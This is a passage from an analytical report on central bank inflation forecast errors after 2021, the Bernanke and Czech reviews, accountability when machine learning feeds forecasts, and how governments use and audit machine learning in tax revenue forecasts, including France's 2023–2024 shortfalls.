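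Interest rate rises during the inflation surge hid part of the forecast error. The Bank of England's August 2021 forecast assumed, as financial markets did, that its interest rate would rise by 0.45 percentage points. The Bank raised it by 5.15 points between December 2021 and September 2023. With smaller increases, inflation would have been higher and the forecast further off, although rate rises take time to work and probably made little difference by the end of 2022.

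### The surge that forecasters missed

In August 2021, the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and return to about 2% by the end of 2023. Inflation averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the Bank's forecast for that quarter. The ECB's December 2021 projection was off by close to 8 points for the end of 2022. Both errors were in forecasts made about a year or more ahead rather than in nowcasts. From 2015 to 2025, the Bank's typical error for annual inflation was 0.2 points in the current quarter, when most of the year's price changes were already known, and 2.4 points a year ahead.

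The Bank of England published its fullest explanation in January 2026. The Bank attributes about 4 of the 8.2 points to energy, because wholesale gas prices rose by more than 600% and the forecast had used gas prices from the futures market. Higher world export prices account for nearly one more point under the Bank's usual assumptions. Staff attribute another 2 points to those export prices affecting British inflation faster and more strongly than usual.

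The Bank classes the last 2 points as "global factors", but it's hard to call them bad luck, because the model is meant to predict how far British prices respond to foreign ones. The energy estimate also comes from a version of the model that the Bank revised after the surge, so it shows how the Bank would assess the gas shock today.

The errors after the peak are harder to excuse. Since August 2021, inflation has averaged nearly 2 percentage points above the Bank's two-year forecasts, and wage growth nearly 3 points above. The Bank's assumptions about energy prices and other outside factors explain little of this. Gas prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. The Bank suspects that higher prices fed into wages and back into prices more strongly than in its models.

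The ECB's explanation for its inflation forecast errors changed between 2022 and 2026. In *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022) examined a miss of 2.0 points just one quarter ahead, the largest since the projections began in 1998. They attributed about three-quarters of recent errors to assumptions, mainly about energy prices, but said the models might also understate how energy costs spread. The ECB (2024) later found that even with perfect knowledge of oil and gas prices, the models would have fallen well short of actual energy inflation in 2022. By July 2026, two ECB economists, Ciccarelli and Kornprobst (2026), wrote in *Still fit for purpose?* that something had been missing from the models. When they reran the projections with actual commodity prices, interest rates and exchange rates, the models still underestimated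 the surge.

A central bank that blames a forecast error on its assumptions implies that nobody could have known, whereas blaming the model implies that somebody might have built a better one. The ECB took several years to move from blaming its assumptions towards blaming its models, partly because staff needed more data to tell a temporary oddity from a lasting fault. By then, the forecast errors were back near their normal size and public interest had faded.

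Both banks also point out, correctly, that other forecasters did no better, and Coroneo found that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts remained accurate compared with common benchmarks. But forecasters who use similar models and the same futures prices will make the same mistakes, so a shared miss doesn't prove that the shock was unforeseeable. In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) blame slow reactions as well as shocks for the misses. The Bank's one-step-ahead errors kept growing in the same direction, and the paper shows that such a run is enough to estimate the new trend and correct the next forecast.

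The Bank says its findings about the forecasts don't imply that the committee set rates wrongly, given what it knew. A member who believed the August 2021 forecast had good reason to wait. By the spring of 2022, though, members had seen several misses in a row, and the relevant question was whether they should still have trusted forecasts from the same source. The Bank's report evaluates forecasts and doesn't cover that question.

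### The Bernanke review

In July 2023 the Court, the Bank of England's board of directors, asked Ben Bernanke to review the Bank's forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) drew on some 60 interviews, a comparison with six other central banks and three weeks at the Bank before a rate decision, including the committee's private meetings. Bernanke judged that unusually large forecast errors had probably been inevitable, and he found the most serious problems in the Bank's forecasting tools.

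Some key software was out of date, and staff did by hand work that a program should have done. Producing the next forecast took so much of their time that they neglected the models. They used COMPASS, the Bank's central model, mainly to combine the results of other models with people's judgements, and no longer to predict the effects of a change in interest rates. COMPASS also assumed that people always expect inflation of 2% in the long run, so its forecasts tended to return to the target whatever happened, and a committee relying on them would start by presuming that its policy would succeed.

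Bernanke also criticised the practice of starting each forecast from the previous one, with staff usually adding new judgements to the old. This makes a gradual change in the economy easy to miss, because nobody has to defend the whole forecast from scratch.

He made twelve recommendations and advised the Bank to repair the tools first. The table lists the main recommendations and their status by mid-2026, according to the Bank's evaluation report and the Bank of England's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026).

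| Recommendation | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Modernise the software that manages data | Under way, with new data systems still to come |
| Replace COMPASS or thoroughly revise it | Revised, with better treatment of energy; still the central model |
| Examine large forecast errors regularly | First report published in January 2026, with its code; more planned |
| Give the committee alternative scenarios and publish some of them | In use, and the Bank is still refining them |
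| Put less weight on the central forecast | Now one of several inputs to the decision |

After two years, the Bank had changed how it evaluates and presents forecasts faster than it had changed the systems that produce them. Bernanke had advised roughly the opposite order. He also asked for significantly more staff time for models and a temporary increase in funding. The Bank is investing more than £100 million a year, much of it in technology, but 446 people are leaving under a voluntary resignation scheme, so its forecasting teams will have to compete for staff.

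In 2012 David Stockton, a former Federal Reserve official, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and criticised its rate-setting committee for not analysing its errors systematically, according to Professional Adviser's *BoE review highlights weaknesses in forecasting ability*. The Bank's own evaluation office studied the errors in 2015 and found that the Bank tended to forecast too much unemployment. Its forecasts continued to do so for the next decade. An outside review can identify a fault, but unless somebody later checks whether the bank has fixed it, the next reviewer may find it again.

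Some economists thought Bernanke should have asked for more. In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected responses from economists who follow the Bank. One of them, Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics, called Bernanke's review a "huge missed opportunity". Castle and colleagues say it left crucial problems unaddressed.

### Prague and Frankfurt

Czech inflation came close to 18%, and the Czech National Bank had been one of the few central banks to depend on a single theory-based model. *External review of the CNB's monetary policy analytical and modelling framework* lists the outside reviewers as a team from the Prague University of Economics and Business, John Muellbauer of Oxford and Roman Šustek of Queen Mary University of London. The bank published their reports along with a description of its models and a survey of other central banks.

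According to *Branching paths* (Hinge, 2025), each reviewer recommended a different combination of models. This was inconvenient for the bank but good for accountability, because the board had to choose among the three recommendations and give reasons. If one famous reviewer had prescribed a model, the board could have said later that it had followed advice. The board decided to have the bank's research department build an alternative forecasting model to supplement the existing one. The bank expected first results by the end of 2025 and said the full process, including testing, could take two to three years.

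The Czech National Bank's *Lessons from high inflation* reports that the governor, Aleš Michl, explained the review by saying that traditional models underestimated global shocks and often failed to forecast inflation. The criticism is fair, but the board is still answerable when it follows a model, because it can override one, as it chose to do with its main model in 2022.

In the ECB's own analysis, Ciccarelli and Kornprobst identify two faults in the old models. The models were linear, so they understated the effect of large energy shocks, especially when inflation was already high. Economists had also estimated them mostly on data from years of low inflation, when firms and workers were slower to react. In the ECB's new estimates, a 10% rise in energy and food prices raises core prices by between 0.12% and 0.22%, depending on the state of the economy, compared with 0.09% in a linear model.

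The ECB has since split energy into fuel, gas and electricity, added indicators of supply shortages and re-estimated its main models. For the March 2026 projections, during the conflict in the Middle East, staff made prices respond more strongly in the more severe scenarios. Machine learning plays only a limited part in these changes. The account is thorough about what the old models lacked, but it was written by staff in the department that maintains them. It leaves out who decided to keep using linear models until the surge exposed their weaknesses, and whether anyone had warned against doing so.

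### Who is responsible for what

Bernanke describes the Bank of England's forecasts as "MPC-owned but staff-led", where MPC stands for Monetary Policy Committee. The law and the Bank's documents set out the roles this table gives to the committee and the Court. The staff rows are a reasonable interpretation of how the work is divided.

| Who | What they answer for | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Model builders | Testing the model and stating where it stops working | The chief economist |
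| Chief economist | The weight each model gets, and telling the committee about doubts | The governor, and Parliament as a committee member |
| Committee members | Their own vote and the judgements they add to the forecast | Parliament |
| Court | Budget, systems and outside reviews | Parliament, through the annual report |
| Parliament | The law that gives the Bank its task, and the quality of its questions | Voters |

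Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, oversees the economists who forecast, votes on interest rates and wrote the foreword to the report on the forecast errors. Philip Lane also oversees forecasters and votes on rates at the ECB. A chief economist who votes knows what the committee needs, but the official best placed to criticise the forecast then also has a vote to defend.

Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee answer publicly for their individual votes. The committee gave evidence at six parliamentary hearings in the year to February 2026. Members also explain their own reasoning in writing to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, as in Bailey's *Report to the Treasury Committee* (2026) and Taylor's *Report to the Treasury Select Committee* (2026). The ECB doesn't publish how its council members vote, so the European Parliament can question the president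 about a decision but can't ask each member to defend a vote.

The Bank of England protects its committee members against personal civil liability if they have acted honestly, in good faith and without recklessness. This is sensible, because members who feared lawsuits would choose whatever was easiest to defend in court. It also means that members answer for a misled decision mainly by explaining it. The public gets little else, so the quality of the explanation matters a good deal.

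No such rule covers the forecast itself. Bernanke found that members had no formal way to dissent from it, even though it was supposed to be the committee's "best collective judgement". The Bank of England now presents the forecast as a staff proposal that a majority of members consider a reasonable baseline. This is more honest about disagreement. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) records that the committee voted 5–4 in February 2026 to hold its rate at 3.75%, and one set of numbers could hardly have expressed what both sides thought. But up to four of the nine members can now reject the baseline without offering their own figures, and the other five have only called it reasonable. If it proves badly wrong, the staff and the committee can each blame the other, because the staff proposed it and the committee accepted it.

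### What a machine learning input would change

On one view, machine learning doesn't change who is accountable, because the committee still decides. Piero Cipollone, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, said in July 2024 that judgement, responsibility and decisions should remain human, according to Agence Europe's *Piero Cipollone believes that AI presents both potential and risks for economy*. The chair of the Bank of England's Court also writes that AI tools enhance human judgement without replacing it. Committees have always relied on material that members can't check for themselves, such as official statistics and models with hundreds of equations. Faulty statistics don't excuse members from appearing before Parliament, and an error in a random forest model wouldn't either.

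The opposing view is that an opaque or purchased input lets everyone deny responsibility. The builders can say the result fell within the range they gave. The chief economist can say the model was one input among many, and the committee can say it relied on the staff. If a language model scored the text inputs, its vendor can say it never promised a forecast.

The inflation surge gives some support to both views. Formal responsibility stayed clear, since Parliament knew whom to question and the Court knew whom to call in. Committee members also used their freedom to depart from the inputs. In August 2022, the Bank of England's forecast assumed that gas prices would stay near their record level, but in November the committee returned to market prices. The committee visibly chose this outside input itself, and the Bank has published the results of that choice.

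But officials can blame something else for their errors even when no machine learning is involved. Both banks attributed much of their error to futures prices, which no official at either bank produced. This was more than an excuse because staff could test it. They put the actual energy prices into the models, ran them again and measured the remaining error. The ECB learned from that remaining error that its models were at fault.

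After a miss, staff can't calculate what the ECB's inflation forest would have predicted with the right gas price or interest rate, because the model has no input for either over the coming year. They also can't use it to measure the effect of policy, because it doesn't forecast inflation at unchanged rates. Its training data already reflect how the bank usually reacted. If the committee raises rates more sharply than it did in similar conditions before, the forecast will tend to be too high, and staff can't rerun the model to find out by how much.

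For now this does limited harm, since the ECB keeps conventional models alongside the forest and can rerun those. Economists could also train a second forest that takes future energy prices and interest rates as inputs. A vendor's language model is a harder case because a bank that didn't save its scores may be unable to reproduce them once the vendor withdraws the model, whereas anyone can still look up the gas futures of August 2021.

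Opacity also limits who can question a forecast. Bloggers found the gold problem in the Atlanta Fed's nowcast within days because the estimate came with a list of its components. A parliamentary committee has few specialists and depends on outsiders like these to tell it what to ask.

In a hypothetical case, a conventional model forecasts inflation of 3.2% and a random forest forecasts 2.4%. Staff average them and report 2.8%, the committee holds rates, and inflation turns out to be 4.0%. The reported forecast was 1.2 percentage points too low, and 0.4 of that came from including the random forest. The builders answer for whether they had tested the random forest in similar conditions, and the chief economist answers for giving it half the weight. The committee answers for holding rates at a forecast of 2.8%, and has to say whether it would have raised them at 3.2%.

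If the bank recorded only the 2.8%, nobody can answer these questions. Recording the two figures separately takes one line in the briefing. The last question needs more than that, because only the members know whether the lower number changed their votes. They would have to say in the minutes whether it did, before anyone knew how inflation turned out.

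## How are machine learning forecasts used and checked in budgets?

A finance ministry commits money for a whole year based on its estimates of growth and tax receipts, whereas a rate-setting committee that acts on a bad forecast can change course a few weeks later. The government also has a motive to prefer high estimates. Several governments are trying machine learning for this work, but public documents show very little use of it in the forecasts that go into a budget. The best documented recent failure, the French revenue shortfalls of 2023 and 2024, involved conventional models, late warnings and optimistic choices.

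### From growth to borrowing

A government plans its spending for the coming year and borrows whatever taxes don't cover. If it expects receipts of 1,000 billion and collects 1% less, it borrows another 10 billion, because it has already promised most of the spending.

Ministries often forecast tax receipts from GDP growth using an elasticity, the percentage by which receipts rise when GDP rises by 1%. GDP here includes price rises, because people pay tax on sums of money. With receipts of 1,000 billion, forecast GDP growth of 4% and an elasticity of 1, next year's receipts are forecast to be 1,040 billion. If growth turns out to be 3%, receipts are 1,030 billion, 10 billion less than forecast. If growth is 4% but the elasticity is 0.4, receipts are 1,016 billion, 24 billion less than forecast, even though the GDP forecast was exactly right. Elasticities do fall this low, and the French Sénat,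 the upper house of parliament, noted one of 0.2 in 2013.

Errors in estimating this year's revenue also carry over into next year's forecast. A ministry that drafts its budget in the autumn hasn't yet collected all of this year's taxes, so it estimates the total and applies next year's expected growth to it. If the estimate is 20 billion too high, next year's forecast starts 20 billion too high as well. Estimating this year's revenue is a nowcasting problem, and probably the part of revenue forecasting where machine learning could help most.

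### What governments actually run

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reports that finance ministries are cautious about AI and use it mainly to automate small tasks and support officials' own analysis. Tax authorities use machine learning more, but for other purposes. The Joint Vienna Institute's *AI Applications for Revenue Mobilization* (2025) describes uses in taxpayer services and enforcement. In November 2025, 27 senior officials from 17 countries met in Vienna to compare projects.

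| Government | What the tool estimates | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, veterans' department | Lifetime cost of each beneficiary | Operational, for spending |
| South Korea | Fiscal risks | Operational, with no documented role in revenue forecasts |
| Sweden | GDP | Working tool, role in the budget unclear |
| France | Towns heading for financial trouble | Pilot |
| Indonesia | Value added tax (VAT) receipts | Pilot |
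| Türkiye | The treasury's cash flow | Pilot, method unclear |
| Russia | Federal revenue | Planned |
| State of Victoria, Australia | Payroll tax and property transfer duty | Research |

The clearest operational case is in Australia and concerns spending. The Department of Veterans' Affairs has a model that simulates each beneficiary's finances over a lifetime, according to the OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025). The department uses the results to cost policies and prepare budget estimates. The OECD's source dates from 2019–20, so the model may have changed since.

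South Korea has the most ambitious system, dBrain+, which dates from 2022 and connects 63 systems at 46 institutions. One of its modules uses AI to look for fiscal risks. Yet tax receipts fell short of the budget forecast by a record 56.4 trillion won in 2023 and by 30.8 trillion in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's tax revenue falls $5.2 bil. won in 2024* (2025). These gaps are about 14% and 8% of the forecasts. Neither the OECD nor The Korea Times connects dBrain+ with the revenue forecasts, so the misses aren't evidence against it. They do show that a government with a great deal of live data can still forecast its receipts badly.

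The OECD describes the Swedish tool more confidently from one text to the next. In the paper above, the National Financial Management Authority "has worked on developing" an application that displays how each input affects a GDP forecast. In *AI in public financial management*, the authority has developed a model that beats Sweden's pre-pandemic official forecasts. In *AI in Government*, it "uses" machine learning to improve GDP forecasts. The OECD doesn't explain in any of the three whether the figures reach the people who write the budget.

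Other governments are at an earlier stage. Slides from PEMPAL (2025), a peer-learning network for finance officials, present an Indonesian treasury system that forecasts VAT with a commercial machine learning product, and a Turkish tool for forecasting cash. In October 2026 the Russian finance ministry announced plans to use AI models to forecast federal revenue, according to Vedomosti's *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026). France's tax agency tried a model on 2,500 municipalities in 2022. It flagged about 1,000 as in financial difficulty, including about 170 that the agency's older algorithm had missed. The OECD doesn't report what happened to those 170 afterwards, so it is unclear whether they were really in difficulty.

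Text plays an even smaller part. Indonesia's AIFA system uses machine learning and word clouds to analyse unstructured data on local governments' finances and performance, but it does so for monitoring, not for forecasting receipts.

### Tests against official forecasts

There are few tests, and most show little or no gain from machine learning. *Applying machine learning in tax revenue forecasting* (Wong and La, 2024), by two officials at Victoria's treasury, compared nine methods on quarterly receipts from June 1992 to December 2019, with some tests extended to 2022. Machine learning didn't improve forecasts of payroll tax, and it beat the benchmark models only "marginally" for the duty that property buyers pay. The 111 quarters of data are a longer record than in any of the live tests of GDP nowcasts, but the study is a backtest, and its benchmarks were models, not the treasury's published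 forecasts.

*Forecasting pandemic tax revenues in a small, open economy* (2021) compares models with official forecasts of Bulgarian income tax and VAT revenue. An ordinary regression on several economic variables was more accurate than the finance ministry on every error measure. A model that only extrapolated past receipts was more accurate than the ministry on squared errors but less accurate on the other measures, which suggests that the ministry was usually closer but made a few larger errors. The study used no machine learning, so it mainly shows that a ministry can have room to improve with older methods.

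*GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, reports that traditional models tend to outperform machine learning at estimating growth, which feeds the revenue forecast. The best machine learning methods were lasso and elastic net (which combines the lasso and ridge penalties), two linear methods that can sometimes beat the traditional models. The Swedish result favors machine learning, but the OECD gives no error figures for it, and a comparison with forecasts from before the pandemic can't show how the model performs in a shock.

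Random forests also have trouble forecasting tax receipts, because receipts rise almost every year and a forest can't predict a value above the highest in its training data. French taxes and social contributions came to €1,194 billion in 2022 and €1,218 billion in 2023, so a forest trained on yearly totals up to 2022 would have been at least €24 billion too low for 2023. The official forecast, which led to a parliamentary inquiry, was wrong by €20.7 billion. Modellers avoid this problem by forecasting growth rates, but they still have to add tax changes by hand. If a government raises VAT from 20% to 21% on sales worth 500 billion, receipts go up by 5 billion, an increase that doesn't appear in the old data.

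### Rules that followed a failed rail contract

The UK's rules for government models also apply to machine learning, but they were prompted by errors in a much simpler kind of model. In October 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled its award of the West Coast rail franchise after finding errors in its calculations. It had left out inflation when working out how much money bidders should put up in case they failed. The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the top official at the Treasury, to review the models that departments relied on. Macpherson recommended that every "business critical" model have one named senior owner and checks that match the risk of using it.

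A working group set up after the review wrote *The Aqua Book* (2015), a guide to producing sound analysis. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (July 2025), is for people who commission and use analysis as well as those who do it and check it. Two of its central ideas are verification, which means checking that the model does what its builders intended, and validation, which means checking that it suits the purpose. In the rail case, verification would have meant checking whether the formula worked, and validation checking whether a figure without inflation was what the department needed.

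The government page *Quality assuring analysis* applies these checks to anything that turns an input into an output, from machine learning models to back-of-the-napkin calculations. A language model's VAT forecast would need the same assurance as a spreadsheet. The American guidance for commercial banks is narrower and leaves out simple arithmetic and generative AI.

The Aqua Book is hard to enforce. *Government Functional Standard GovS 010, Analysis* states that departments "should" follow it, but defines "should" as a recommendation. A ministry that took the book seriously would still have to find a reviewer who understands a random forest and decide how wrong a revenue model can be before its owner must withdraw it.

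### A yearly list of errors, and a public register

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), rather than the finance ministry, has made the UK's official forecast since 2010. The OBR is a fiscal council, an independent body that makes or assesses budget forecasts. The law requires it to assess the accuracy of its forecasts at least once a year, so it has less choice than central banks over when to examine its errors.

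In March 2024 the OBR forecast borrowing of £87 billion for the financial year 2024–25. Actual borrowing was £152 billion, £65 billion more, according to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). Total receipts were in line with the forecast, but spending was much higher because inflation and interest rates stayed up and the government raised departments' budgets in autumn 2024. The OBR has to assume that stated policy won't change, so part of the gap comes from a political decision rather than a modelling fault.

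The OBR's total was accurate, but it overestimated income tax from people who file their own returns and made a large error on corporation tax, so other errors must have cancelled these out. The report lists the taxes whose models need work and what staff will do about them, and a database tracks each item from year to year. For example, staff found that higher interest rates took longer than expected to raise tax on savings, so the model now gives weight to the previous year's rate. Outsiders could use such a database to judge whether a machine learning model was worth keeping, but the report's priorities are all conventional equations and tax models, and none involves machine learning. The forecast itself starts from the judgements of the OBR's committee, which staff enter into a large model that the Treasury first built in 1970.

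The UK also has a public register of algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Its guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, covers statistical models as well as AI when they significantly influence decisions that affect the public. The register includes the supercomputer that the Met Office, the national weather service, uses for its forecasts, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Computer Weekly names a Treasury tool that sorts correspondence. Neither account mentions a tool for forecasting tax. One could argue that a revenue forecast influences every decision in a budget and belongs on the register whatever its method. Registration would be an easy way for the public to learn when a department moves from a regression to a random forest.

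### France, 2023 and 2024

The French government expected a public deficit of 5.0% of GDP in 2023, but the deficit was 5.5%. For 2024 it expected 4.4%, and the deficit was 5.8%. Most of the difference came from lower-than-expected taxes and social contributions. They fell short by €20.7 billion in 2023, or 1.7% of the expected total, and by €40.1 billion in 2024, or about 3%, according to *Causes de la variation et des écarts des prévisions fiscales et budgétaires* (Ciotti and Lefèvre, 2025), the report of an inquiry by the lower house's finance committee.

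The second figure is largely the first one carried forward.

| Source of the 2024 shortfall | € billion |
|---|---|
| Lower starting point after the 2023 shortfall | 20.7 |
| Delayed effects of 2023 and earlier data | 10.9 |
| Weaker growth than forecast | 7.2 |
| Lower elasticity than forecast | 6.8 |
| New tax measures | −5.5 |
| Total | 40.1 |

Before the new measures, €31.6 billion (69%) of the €45.6 billion gap came from an error in the forecast's starting point. The corporation tax system made this worse. The finance ministry had expected companies' taxable profits to grow by 14% in 2023, but they grew by only 1%. Companies pay instalments based on the previous year's profits and settle the balance later, so overestimating 2023 profits made both payments in 2024 lower than forecast.

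Forecasters at the French Treasury, the ministry's economic department, had inferred taxable profits from companies' operating surplus. In 2023 much of the rise in that surplus came from the state electricity company EDF. The inspectors who reviewed the forecasts told the committee that the Treasury seldom looked at single sectors, and that its usual methods are normally more reliable than a count of individual companies. They found no evidence that anyone had deliberately left the EDF figures out.

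Machine learning played no documented part in the forecasts. The inspectors described the Treasury's methods as econometric models and microsimulation, which applies the tax rules to a sample of taxpayers. It is doubtful that machine learning would have helped. A random forest given the same national surplus would have had the same problem with EDF. A model that used company accounts might have caught it. On the IMF's advice, South Korea's ministry has considered adding such data despite the tax service's opposition, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Additional Review of 'Individual Corporate Tax' in Water Balance Model*. But the inquiry also found that officials had ignored available information on social contributions, which a better algorithm wouldn't have fixed.

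By the end of October 2023, early enough for the government to respond, officials were warning that falling receipts threatened its forecast of a 4.9% deficit for that year. The government repeated the forecast in December. In February 2024, two months after the budget had become law, it cut its growth forecast and cancelled €10 billion of spending by decree. Parliament and the public learned of the likely 2023 deficit from the press on 20 March, according to the Sénat's *Dégradation des finances publiques octobre 2023* (2024). The Sénat opened its own inquiry a week later.

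The lower house gave its finance committee the powers of a commission of inquiry, and the committee held 27 hearings over six months. It questioned the finance inspectors, the Bank of France's head of economic studies, former ministers and two former prime ministers, Michel Barnier and Élisabeth Borne. Borne testified under oath. No central banker has faced such an inquiry over the forecasts of the inflation surge described above.

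The members disagreed about blame. Éric Coquerel, the committee's left-wing chair, called the overestimate a political error by governments that believed their tax cuts would pay off. Mathieu Lefèvre, one of the two rapporteurs and a member of the governing party, called it a major technical accident. Coquerel cited the inspectors' finding that almost 80% of the 2023 gap arose outside revenue forecasting. By that estimate, better revenue models of any kind could have closed only about a fifth of the gap.

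In November 2024 the government appointed a committee of nine economists and budget experts, and in March 2025 it promised to publish an analysis of forecast errors every year and a section on uncertainty in the budget documents. The inspectors said that the Treasury had taken up their suggestion to analyse corporate profits by sector. The rapporteurs made 23 joint recommendations, one of which would require a published explanation whenever the gap exceeds 0.2% of GDP. Lefèvre went further and wanted the High Council of Public Finances, the French fiscal council, to take over the tax forecasts entirely, as the OBR does. Given the inspectors' 80% figure, this wouldn't have prevented most of the miss, but the council would have decided when to announce it.

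### The pull towards a higher number

A flattering forecast for a central bank shows inflation returning to target, and nobody gets any money from it. For a finance ministry, it is a high estimate of receipts. On paper, raising an estimate of 1,000 billion by 1% removes the need for 10 billion in spending cuts or borrowing. A minister also approves the ministry's estimate, whereas the ECB's Governing Council doesn't endorse its staff's projections and no government may instruct the bank.

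The evidence that ministries make overly optimistic forecasts is mixed. From 1970 to 2014, Pakistan's government overestimated federal tax revenue by more than 5% two-thirds of the time, according to a study cited in *Federal Tax Revenue Forecasting of Pakistan* (2023). The Bulgarian study tested official forecasts for upward bias and found none. Ciotti and Lefèvre found no proven optimistic bias in France's recent one-year forecasts, but the medium-term ones were far too optimistic.

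Pressure can affect a forecast without anyone falsifying a number. In autumn 2023 the ministry raised its VAT forecast by €0.6 billion from the figure its departments had agreed in August. The inspectors called this a favourable assumption, and VAT later came in €2.4 billion under the forecast. The inquiry also suggests that officials held back exceptionally bad forecasts for psychological reasons. The inspectors recommend that officials give ministers a central forecast with a range around it, so that a minister who wants a higher figure has to choose it openly. Olivier Garnier of the Bank of France doubted that publishing ranges would help, because in his experience everyone looks only at the central figure.

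Machine learning could ease this pressure or hide it. A model that nobody adjusts provides a baseline for measuring what officials and ministers changed. But models are now easy to build, so a ministry can have many. Suppose it runs five unbiased models, each with a typical error of 1% of receipts. If the errors are independent and the ministry always adopts the highest forecast, it will overestimate receipts by 1.16% on average, or 11.6 billion on 1,000 billion. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is more realistic for models that share data, the overestimate is still about 5 billion. Each model would pass an Aqua Book check. To prevent this bias, the ministry would have to name the model, or the average of models, before anyone sees the year's figures, and publish what the others predicted.
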